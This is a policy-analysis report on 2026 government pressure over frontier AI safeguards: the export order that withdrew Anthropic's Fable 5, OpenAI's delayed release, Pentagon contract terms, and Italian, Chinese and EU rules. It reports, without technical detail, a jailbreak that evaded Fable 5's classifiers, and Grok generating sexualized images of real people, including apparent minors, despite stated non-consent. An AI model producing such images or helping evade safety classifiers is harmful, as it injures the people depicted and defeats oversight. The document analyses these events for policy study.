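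The government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes a White House official calling the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including several weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. Officials still had some reason to worry, because Fable 5 shared its underlying model with the much less restricted Mythos 5, and a safeguard with one gap may have others.

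The Commerce Department can't put an American developer on the Entity List, but it can restrict what the developer exports. It did so with an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license, effective immediately. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether the letter had a sound legal basis. The regulation cited in the letter covers military-intelligence uses in a short list of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to all foreign nationals. Export rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. But Fable 5's users receive only its answers, not its parameters or source code, and the department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

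The government could reply that foreign developers can copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on its answers, so access gives away some of the technology. Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

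No court settled the question before the government lifted the order. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on June 23, while Anthropic negotiated. The 2018 export statute exempts decisions made under it from most ordinary review of agency action, so Anthropic would have had more trouble winning a quick injunction like the one it obtained in March.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic screens requests to Fable 5 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous exchanges. It sets them to also block some requests that are probably harmless, as a margin for error. Anthropic says the Amazon method only got past the classifiers on requests within this margin. The company still trained a new classifier that blocks the method in more than 99 percent of cases and sends the request to an older model. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the new safeguards.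 The added protection also makes Fable 5 refuse more ordinary coding and debugging requests, and CyberScoop expected the model to become harder to use for defensive security work.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, computing power for joint research, and help in developing a common industry standard. The law firm Steptoe described several of these promises as conditions of Fable 5's return, while Anthropic presented them partly as a continuation of existing work. The controls ended on June 30, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

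In February Anthropic risked billions of dollars in revenue to keep two restrictions, but in June it met the government's demand in under three weeks. The June demand was much easier to meet, since Anthropic already wanted strong safeguards and only had to accept more false alarms. The loss was also certain, because the models were already off the market, and officials could let them return as soon as they were satisfied. If Sacks's account is right, a request alone had failed, so the order probably changed the company's decision.

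The order was coercion rather than general regulation, since officials reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities. Hegseth publicly celebrated it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticized the decision for following no formal test or agreed threshold, making it hard to tell whether this was a safety measure or an attempt to crush a company the government disliked.

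Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four questions: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find the method. By Anthropic's own tests, the Amazon method would score very low on the first question. A government using such a scale could tell developers in advance when it would act.

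Anthropic said it would keep refining the new classifier to let more legitimate work through. In August it narrowed Fable 5's biology safeguards for the same purpose, which cut the number of times the model handed a query to a weaker one by about 85 percent, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The June order did not concern biology, but the change shows how easily a developer can adjust such safeguards after release. The promise of early access may last longer than the classifier's current restrictions, because it covers future models.

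### OpenAI's delay and an unpublished framework

Four months after the Fable 5 order, outsiders still did not know the government's rules for releasing powerful models. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asked which models the rules cover, who may read the rules, and whether they prevent developers from sharing models with other governments.

The rules come from an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can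 work with officials to choose those partners. By its own terms, the order does not authorize mandatory licensing.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes earlier agreements that gave a federal standards agency access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's major models for testing before release. The government's influence over who else could use a model, and when, was new in June.

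Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI began a limited preview on June 26 and released the model broadly on July 9. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it agreed because this looked like the best way to reach a wider release within weeks, but that such a process should not become the long-term default. The company had already spent several weeks strengthening the model's safeguards before the preview. The resulting release restriction lasted 13 days, and there is little sign that the request changed the model itself.

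The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the request was voluntary in name only, since the government had removed a rival's models two weeks earlier. The center is a liberal advocacy group, and Conner wrote both this article and the Lawfare one, so the two are not independent. The timing fits his argument, but OpenAI also wanted good relations with officials who were still designing the framework, and it might have agreed to a short delay without any threat. Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and asks Congress for clear rules and court review.

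The administration finalized the framework in August but did not publish it. In early November it refused to release key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement reached after the group sued, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, observed that only the big companies had read the rules. Smaller developers have to guess what officials will accept. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether the government might use early review to extract concessions from developers, and a secret standard would make them harder to detect.

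The framework also leaves out open-weight models, including Chinese ones, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). If American developers add safeguards that customers dislike, some customers can switch to a model that no government reviewed. Officials also could not recall an open-weight model released without review if they later judged it dangerous.

### Blocking Grok

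In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

On January 9, X limited Grok's image tools on its network to paying subscribers. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day and Malaysia the day after. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, which can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, opened an investigation on January 12. Two days later, X announced that Grok on its network would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also said it would block users from generating such images where they are illegal. The Philippines blocked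 Grok at about this time.

All three Asian countries restored access by February 1, after X promised further safeguards. Reuters reporters tested Grok in mid-January, after the announcement, and got sexualized images from 45 of 55 prompts, even though they often told it that the person had not consented. In a second round later that month, they got such images from 29 of 43 prompts. X had been more successful at stopping Grok from posting these images publicly than at stopping it from making them.

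It is hard to say how much the blocks contributed, because California had opened its own investigation, British ministers were openly discussing a ban, and X also needed Apple and Google to keep carrying its app. The three Asian markets were probably worth less to xAI than these other relationships. The blocks did give X a clear condition for regaining access, but officials lifted them after promises and some visible changes, before anyone had shown that the safeguards worked reliably.

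### Italy's orders to chatbot companies

Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data in March 2023, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. The regulator then published a list of changes it wanted. Four weeks after the withdrawal, ChatGPT returned with a fuller privacy notice, a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training, and a screen asking Italian users to confirm their age.

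OpenAI could build the notice and the form quickly, and the regulator could check them by visiting the website. Reliable age checks took much longer. The regulator had asked for a proper system by September 2023. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, partly because it found that the company still had no adequate one. A Rome court later annulled the fine. OpenAI later introduced software that estimates users' ages, but by then it also faced lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, so the Italian order can explain only part of that change.

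Luka, which makes the companion app Replika, received a similar order in February 2023 over risks to children and emotionally fragile people. That month it removed erotic role-play for all users, then restored it in March for those who had joined before February. The timing suggests a connection between the removal and the Italian order but does not prove one. In 2025 the regulator fined Luka €5 million and found that its age checks were still deficient.

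When Italy's data protection regulator asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025 how it handled personal data, the company withdrew its app from Italian app stores and replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Italy's competition authority had more success with a narrower demand, closing a separate case in January 2026 after DeepSeek agreed to warn Italian users more clearly that the chatbot can make things up. Adding a warning costs a company almost nothing, but changing how it collects data can affect how it trains its models.

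### China's conditions of sale

China can obtain content restrictions without blocking a chatbot, because developers have to accept them before launch. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow rules against content that threatens state power, national unity or "core socialist values". Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register. By March 2025, 346 services had registered.

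A technical document issued in 2024 sets out how a company can demonstrate compliance. The developer keeps at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer, including questions about politics, history and Chinese culture. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. Without the limit on refusals, a developer could pass by making the model refuse anything political. The developer also has to test the model on at least 1,000 questions sampled from a larger set, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.

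These rules resemble general regulation more than coercion. They have lasted because a developer that dropped the restrictions would risk losing its home market. Most developers also want to serve Chinese businesses and local governments, so they have little reason to resist.

The restrictions are less durable outside China. DeepSeek published the parameters of its R1 model in January 2025, and within a month the American company Perplexity had released a version retrained to answer questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.

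States can also use safety procedures for their own political ends, as with censorship in China. Chinese officials describe these limits as preventing harm, but many people who live under them would call them harmful.

### Purchasing conditions and "woke AI"

The US government has tried to influence model behavior through its own purchases. In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving accurate, objective answers and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers should not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

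In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance requiring agencies to put the principles into contracts and obtain basic documents about the model, including its acceptable use policy and a summary of its abilities and limits. The supplier must also give users a way to report bad answers. A supplier that loses its contract for breaking the principles may have to pay for removing the model.

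An agency can check that the documents exist more easily than it can show that a model is neutral. A model asked about a disputed subject might present both sides equally, follow the weight of scientific evidence or decline to answer, and officials could call any of these biased. To avoid excessive detail, the order lets suppliers comply through disclosure, so a supplier can satisfy much of it without retraining a model.

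OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in the autumn of 2025. The tests are weak evidence that Trump's order changed their models, because both companies had worked on the problem before the order and commercial customers also dislike a model that lectures them. Enforcement looks uneven. Grok praised Hitler in public posts weeks before Trump signed the order, yet in September 2025 the government agreed to offer Grok to agencies for 42 cents each.

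A supplier can accept both this order and the Pentagon's later "all lawful uses" terms, but it then has less control over how its model is trained and used.

### American pressure on European rules

A government that demands safeguards may have to give way to a more powerful government. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he thought discriminated against American companies. In December the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The US Trade Representative then threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies, naming the French AI developer Mistral among others. The State Department also barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law.

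The EU did weaken some of its plans for AI. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the August 2026 start of rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone most of these rules until December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products until August 2028.

American threats probably contributed to the delay, but Europeans had strong reasons of their own for it. More than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause in July 2025, and the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. Lutnick's offer of lower steel and aluminum tariffs in return for changes to digital rules came five days after the Commission had published its proposal. The EU also resisted some of the pressure. It brought rules for general-purpose AI models into force on schedule in August 2025, and it fined X despite the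 threats. The May agreement added a ban on AI tools for making sexual images of people without their consent, which European lawmakers had sought after the Grok affair.

Canada is a clearer case of a threat working. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. Trump had made one specific demand that the Canadian government could meet at once. A government could use the same method against a safety rule.

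### Nvidia between Washington and Beijing

Nvidia, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, has faced opposite demands from two governments. Bills introduced in the US Congress in May 2025 would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location, so that officials could detect smuggling to China.

A location check can use the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed reply. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond and the message has to go both ways, so

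maximum distance = 150 km × round-trip time in milliseconds.

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it can't be more than 300 kilometers away. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometers from Singapore, would need at least 30 milliseconds. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where a chip is, since the network may be congested.

Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia on July 31, 2025 to explain possible "backdoors" in its H20 chip, citing the American proposals for tracking. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or remote off switches and should not have them. In September, China reportedly told its largest technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip. Beijing also wanted to promote Chinese chipmakers, so it might have discouraged these purchases even without the dispute over tracking.

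In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built software that can estimate where its chips are. Nvidia said it could not use the software to shut a chip down. Because customers choose whether to install it, the company could offer Washington a tool without forcing it on Chinese buyers, but smugglers would not install it. A mandatory check would be more useful to American officials, but it would also confirm the fear behind China's objections.

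An AI developer could face the same problem if one government required it to report dangerous uses and another treated such reports as spying. The developer might sell a different version in each market, as X offered to do with some of Grok's images, but a location check built into every chip can't vary by market.

### Which demands produced lasting safeguards

Companies responded fastest when officials could test the result. Anthropic blocked one jailbreak and OpenAI built an online form, each within weeks. But a company can meet a narrow test without solving the wider problem. A classifier that stops the Amazon method may miss the next jailbreak, and users can lie when asked their age.

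Vague demands can make companies more cautious because the limit is unclear. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 while the government was still writing its framework. Such caution can fade when officials lose interest, and it is hard to distinguish from a wish to please them. Another likely outcome, as the neutrality rule shows, is that suppliers produce documents officials can check but leave the model mostly unchanged.

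The safeguards that have lasted best are China's refusals and the privacy notices and objection form that OpenAI introduced after the Italian order. Both fall under general rules that stayed in force after a company gained market access. Officials could retest the safeguards at any time, and competitors had to meet similar requirements. A one-time order gives a company less reason to keep a safeguard after the order ends, unless the company already wanted it.

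Governments also tend to be more precise about demands that are easy to meet, so some of the compliance attributed to precision is due to that ease. Italian officials gave a fairly clear description of the age checks they wanted and set a deadline, but OpenAI took years to introduce anything close to them.

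## Market evidence: who took the contracts, on what terms, and what happened to norms

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, so the Pentagon needed other models for its classified networks. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours, and by May the Pentagon had signed with eight companies. The terms of those agreements help show which safety norms a supplier could keep and still get an agreement.

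### The companies that took Anthropic's place

Google signed an agreement in late April, joining OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI in giving the Pentagon broad access for classified work, according to Tom's Hardware. On May 1 the War Department announced agreements with SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the startup Reflection. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reported that these companies' models would replace Claude on the classified networks.

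MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that officials described the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use". Oracle (2026) used similar words for its own agreement. In July the Office of Senator Warren objected in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department had released no meaningful information about contractual guardrails. Outsiders can therefore compare only OpenAI's terms, which the company partly published, and Google's, which reporters described. They can say little about the terms for xAI and the other companies.

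Cameron Stanley, who heads AI at the Pentagon, did not want the department to rely on any one company, according to Tom's Hardware. With eight suppliers, the department loses less when one of them refuses to allow a use, so the next company that wants to keep a restriction will need a larger lead in quality than Anthropic had.

### How OpenAI's and Google's terms compare

OpenAI published the main clauses of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The information about Google's terms comes from a press report that, according to The Jerusalem Post, Reuters could not verify.

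| | Limits Anthropic kept | OpenAI's published terms | Google's reported terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Model may not direct weapons on its own where law or department policy requires human control | Model "should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight |
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | Model "should not be used for" mass surveillance |
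| Technical safeguards | A monitor that could not intervene | OpenAI runs its own filters, in the cloud only | Google helps adjust its filters when the government asks |
| Who decides | Anthropic could refuse an exception but could not see or stop a use | All lawful purposes, but OpenAI controls its filters and can end the contract over a breach | Google cannot veto lawful decisions |

OpenAI's weapons clause depends on rules that the Pentagon largely writes itself. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons sets standards for testing and human judgment but does not ban such weapons. If the Pentagon approved one under its own policy, the clause would not clearly stop it from using OpenAI's model in the weapon.

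OpenAI relies more on where the model runs. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on the weapon itself, while its contract allows only cloud use. The argument makes sense for a drone that loses its connection, but a model in the cloud could still choose targets for other systems to attack. Google's reported wording expressly covers target selection, but it uses "should not", which is weaker than "shall not".

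The first version of OpenAI's surveillance clause banned only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information and tied that ban to a list of existing laws. After several days of criticism, OpenAI and the department added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. The limit on purchased data seems to go beyond existing law, since agencies have bought location records that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. Amodei had complained about this kind of legal gap. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for the department to gather Americans' data while looking for foreigners. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies within the department, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement.

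Google's reported sentence on surveillance is harder to interpret. It names mass surveillance and autonomous weapons together, then adds "without appropriate human oversight and control". If that phrase applies to both, Google's terms would allow mass surveillance as long as a person supervised it.

OpenAI's strongest argument concerns technical safeguards. It wrote that other developers had reduced their guardrails for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. That fits Judge Lin's finding that Anthropic could not enforce its limits by technical means. OpenAI says it can run and update classifiers to check that nobody crosses its limits, and that staff with security clearances will take part. If the report is accurate, Google gave up much of this control.

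### Whether OpenAI's safeguards bind

Hegseth had just refused Anthropic's two limits, so many people doubted that he had accepted them from OpenAI. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* recounts the suspicion that OpenAI's safeguards had to be weaker, or even "completely toothless". The Intercept (2026) reported that OpenAI's shifting explanations that week raised further doubts about its willingness to resist the government. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made the same objection to Google's agreement, calling its limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" (quoted in Axios, *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026).

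OpenAI said the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they exist today, so the government could not loosen the limits by changing a policy. But the clauses it published give a version date only for the weapons directive. The ban itself refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy", which a court could read as including whatever policy is in force at the time.

OpenAI also said it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. Such a right protects a norm only if the supplier can detect a breach and withstand the consequences of ending the contract. OpenAI's filters and cleared staff make it more likely to learn of a breach on a classified network. But ending the contract would risk the treatment Anthropic received, and the D.C. Circuit's September ruling increased that risk.

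Google and OpenAI both say they have the same two red lines as Anthropic. In that sense the norms survived at all three companies. The department objected mostly to a supplier having the final say. Under its reported terms, Google gives up that say but keeps a statement of the norm. OpenAI's terms are in between, since the department can use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes but the company keeps its filters.

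OpenAI told the government that it opposed Anthropic's designation and asked the department to offer the same terms to every developer. If Anthropic had accepted those terms, OpenAI would have lost much of the advantage it gained that night. So although OpenAI took the business, its conduct was more complicated than the permissive supplier's in the earlier model.

A supplier can also keep a norm by declining particular work. In February, after an internal ethics review, Google left a Pentagon contest that offered $100 million in prizes for voice-controlled drone swarms. It still got its classified agreement two months later. The department is apparently much more willing to tolerate a company that declines a project than one that restricts how the military uses a product it has already bought.

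### A contract condition for every supplier

A week after the break with Anthropic, the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed similar terms for civilian agencies. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It would also have barred the system from refusing to produce an answer or analysis because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", and would have overridden any conflicting terms of service.

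These terms would have made the Pentagon's demand a condition for any developer selling AI through the GSA's main contracts. They would have ruled out most usage restrictions and probably many live filters. But the draft did not require suppliers to retrain a model or alter its parameters, so it left trained refusals largely unaffected. A developer that wanted to keep a norm would have had good reason to move it from the contract into the model, where it is harder for officials to detect. That could have increased the fear of hidden limits that the Pentagon had already expressed about Claude.

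Industry objected, and the GSA withdrew both terms in June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) explains that the revised license covered only the purposes defined in each contract and the features already on sale. The revision was stricter on political neutrality because it required suppliers to "ensure" compliance with the government's principles, whereas the earlier version had required only commercial efforts.

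The GSA softened that too in the final version. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that suppliers must use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritize accuracy and objectivity. The government can test the model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. Suppliers must also report any change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails within seven days, so the clause also gives safeguards some support.

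The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026. The GSA issued it as a deviation from its usual rules, which lets the agency apply it before the formal rulemaking that is still to come. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause takes precedence over conflicting company policies and terms of service. It could therefore still override a vendor's usage restriction. Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, as saying that the wording leaves "a little bit of room" for officials to force a vendor to act against its wishes. He still thought it was much better than the first draft.

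The GSA's retreat contrasts with the Pentagon's dispute with one company. The GSA's rule was general, so it affected Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir as well as AI developers, and all of them could comment on it publicly without risking a designation. They could object to an unlimited license without agreeing with Anthropic about weapons or surveillance. In the defense market, however, Hegseth's January memorandum still requires "any lawful use" language, so the milder civilian clause helps a developer only with its civilian sales.

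### Anthropic's revenue and customers

During the dispute, Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose from $14 billion in mid-February to more than $30 billion in early April, according to the company's announcements. Ramp, which issues payment cards to businesses, found that the share of its customers paying for Anthropic's products rose from about 24 percent in February to about 34 percent in April. Ramp's customers include many young technology companies, which have less to fear from the Pentagon than defense contractors do.

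Some consumers rewarded the refusal. Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store, and the analytics company Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of ChatGPT nearly quadrupled in one day after OpenAI announced its deal. A one-day jump is weak evidence of lasting revenue, and most of Anthropic's sales are to businesses. The public reaction may have mattered more for its effect on OpenAI, which tightened its surveillance clause within three days.

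None of this shows that the full threat was harmless, because Judge Lin suspended most of it within a month. Customers with annual contracts had little time to leave, and many probably waited to see what she would do. Anthropic's growth is good evidence that the company could withstand the Pentagon exclusion that remained, but it doesn't show whether it could have withstood a boycott that lasted a year and reached its cloud suppliers.

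Growth can also hide losses, since a company whose revenue rate rises by $16 billion in under two months could lose $2 billion of business to frightened customers without any visible decline. Demand for AI coding tools was rising fast in those months, so Anthropic would have grown anyway, and no one can observe how much more it would have sold without the threats. Slower growth would not prove harm either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that growth slowed in the third quarter, after the June withdrawal of Fable 5, but the slowdown could have had many other causes.

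In October 2026, Anthropic filed an S-1, the document a company submits to US regulators before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warned that the government's actions and attitudes toward the company could cause lost revenue, disruption and damage to its reputation (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). It also told investors that its position on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, 2026).

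The warnings show that Anthropic's lawyers considered the risk worth disclosing, but not how large they thought it was. *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) points out that companies routinely warn about changes in government policy. They do so partly because investors can sue over a risk that a company left out. The same filing lists human extinction among the risks, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

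Anthropic's accounts are better evidence of what it can afford. Mowshowitz calculates from the filing that the company had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. It could survive losing every government contract, and even several billion dollars of other sales. But it had promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, about six times its cash. It can meet those commitments only if revenue keeps growing or investors keep lending, so a threat that frightened both customers and investors could still force it to reconsider a safety norm.

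### Costs to contractors that had built on Claude

The Pentagon exclusion also burdened companies that had no part in the dispute. Four technology trade associations described these burdens to the D.C. Circuit in an April brief, TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). Their members use Claude to write code, test products for security and find software vulnerabilities. Contractors often cannot tell which lines of code in a finished product Claude wrote.

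The exclusion covers how contractors do their work for the department as well as what they deliver. On March 6 the department's chief information officer gave contractors 180 days to confirm in writing that they had complied, and allowed exemptions only in "rare and extraordinary circumstances". Members reported that contracting officers were demanding changes within days or weeks. Some had found no good substitute for Claude for certain tasks, and replacing it would in some cases take at least six months.

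The brief from TechNet and the other associations is weak evidence of how much contractors spent, because the associations supported Anthropic, named no companies and gave no total cost. It is better evidence of how a narrow exclusion can spread. A company that sells one product to both the military and commercial customers cannot easily keep Claude out of only the military version. It may find it cheaper to stop using Claude for the whole product, even though the law doesn't require it.

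A contractor that would need six months to rebuild its product without Claude has a strong reason to delay and lobby against the exclusion. Once it has rebuilt around another model, it has the same reason not to go back. Contractors starting a new product can avoid this rebuilding by never using Claude, and that lost business would not appear in a count of canceled contracts.

### Norms that companies relaxed without a threat

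Developers were relaxing their limits before the government threatened anyone. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a ban on using its products to develop weapons or hurt people. At the time, it was starting to work with the Pentagon on cybersecurity.

Meta's terms for its open-weight Llama models also forbade military uses. In November 2024 the company made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors, days after Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had adapted a Llama model. Meta had no way to stop the Chinese researchers, so its restriction mainly limited customers who chose to follow it.

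After thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, in which Google helped the Pentagon analyze drone video, the company promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 it removed the promise from its AI principles, and its executives cited global competition for leadership in AI. Staff objected to the classified agreement in 2026, but Google signed it anyway (Fortune, 2026). Google seems to have expected to lose few staff by signing.

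Anthropic changed a more fundamental norm in February 2026. Its scaling policy, which sets out the safeguards it will use as models become more capable, had committed it to pause training if it could not make a model adequately safe. Under the revised policy, a pause depends partly on what competitors are doing. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one careful developer stopped while others continued. It published the change on the day Amodei met Hegseth, but the Pentagon's demands concerned usage restrictions, not training. The company's later filing is consistent with its stated reason, and Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier development on its own.

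Four companies weakened important norms in just over two years. There is no public evidence that a government had threatened any of them with losing anything beyond that government's own business. They wanted government customers, or they did not want to fall behind rivals. Most kept a narrower version of the norm.

### What coercion adds to competition

The norms that the government threatened most openly have lasted longer at Anthropic than several that no one threatened. This is probably another selection effect. A government has no reason to threaten a company that will trade a restriction for a contract, so it threatens companies over the restrictions they value most. Anthropic had already dropped most of its limits on the Pentagon in ordinary bargaining.

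Rivals' contracts also show no clear effect of the threats. The January memorandum required "any lawful use" language from every supplier, so OpenAI and Google would have faced that demand even if Hegseth had simply let Anthropic's contract end. Google's reported terms are looser than OpenAI's, and Google signed after the government had punished Anthropic. But two contracts are too few to show a trend, and the companies may have wanted different things from the start.

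The threats had a clearer effect on what Anthropic stood to lose by refusing than on the contract terms, because they also put its other customers and its cloud suppliers at risk. Hegseth also set a three-day deadline, which left little time to negotiate a compromise like the surveillance clause OpenAI obtained the following week. A smaller company without billions in cash might well have signed.

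Open threats attract attention, which is a disadvantage for the government. Few people outside the industry noticed when OpenAI edited its usage policy in 2024, while the 2026 dispute brought Anthropic new users and support from trade associations, and led to a court case. For a government that only wants a restriction gone, offering money to several competing suppliers has been quieter and has worked at least as well.

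### Open-weight models as suppliers that cannot withdraw consent

A government can avoid a supplier's restrictions altogether by downloading an open-weight model. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that a government holding a model's weights no longer depends on the developer's policies, finances or staff. The developer cannot switch the model off or watch how the government uses it.

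The Pentagon's choices suggest that open models have not caught up with the best closed ones, contrary to another of Grogan's claims. It signed with several developers of closed models, and the National Security Agency began using Mythos while the Pentagon was excluding the model's developer. For the hardest tasks, officials apparently still thought a closed model was worth the trouble of dealing with a supplier.

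Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which makes them awkward for American agencies to use. The first draft of the GSA's AI clause banned foreign AI outright. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected over the summer to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. The final clause relaxes some foreign-control requirements for models whose code and training data are public, but not for models that publish only their weights. Officials have a reason for the distinction, since weights alone do not show what a developer trained the model to do. Government lawyers raised the same worry about Claude. An agency that downloads a model prevents its developer from interfering later, but the developer could still have hidden something in it beforehand.

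American open-weight models avoid the problem of foreign control. Two of the Pentagon's eight suppliers, Nvidia and Reflection, develop them. OpenAI has also released some, called gpt-oss, which weakens one of the safeguards in its contract. OpenAI promised not to put its models on devices such as drones, where they could power autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon can run gpt-oss on its own hardware without asking OpenAI.

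These models are less capable than the ones OpenAI supplies through the cloud, but guiding a drone may not need the most capable model. A usage restriction on a closed model therefore probably prevents the most harm when the forbidden task is difficult, such as combining many kinds of records to track millions of people. Even then, the restriction protects less each time a developer publishes a better open-weight model, which the developer cannot take back.

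## Evidence on relocation: companies, staff and computing power

A government can get around a developer's restrictions by downloading an open-weight model, but a developer that wants to get away from a government has to move its company, staff and computing power, most of which stay partly within that government's reach even after the move.

### What a developer would have to move

The table takes the case of an American developer moving to an allied country.

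| What the developer needs | How hard it is to move | What hold Washington keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Shareholders have to agree, and regulators may object | The Entity List, which covers foreign companies |
| Staff | People can emigrate, but not all will | License rules on sharing controlled technology with foreigners |
| Model weights | Copying them takes hours | A letter requiring an export license |
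| Data centers | New ones take years to build | Full jurisdiction over the ones left behind |
| Chips | Easy to ship, hard to replace | Export rules that follow the chips abroad |
| Investors | Most stay where they are | Limits on American investment, so far aimed at countries such as China |
| Customers | Most stay where they are | Purchasing bans and export orders |

Moving the headquarters would change which tools Washington could use. The Defense Production Act would be harder to apply to a British company than to an American one, but the Commerce Department could put the British company on the Entity List. Washington might also block the move. If the developer left by merging with a foreign company, the merger would come under the US system for screening foreign takeovers. Zhou (2026) notes in *The Meta-Manus deal* that this screening depends more on the substance of a deal than on its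 legal form.

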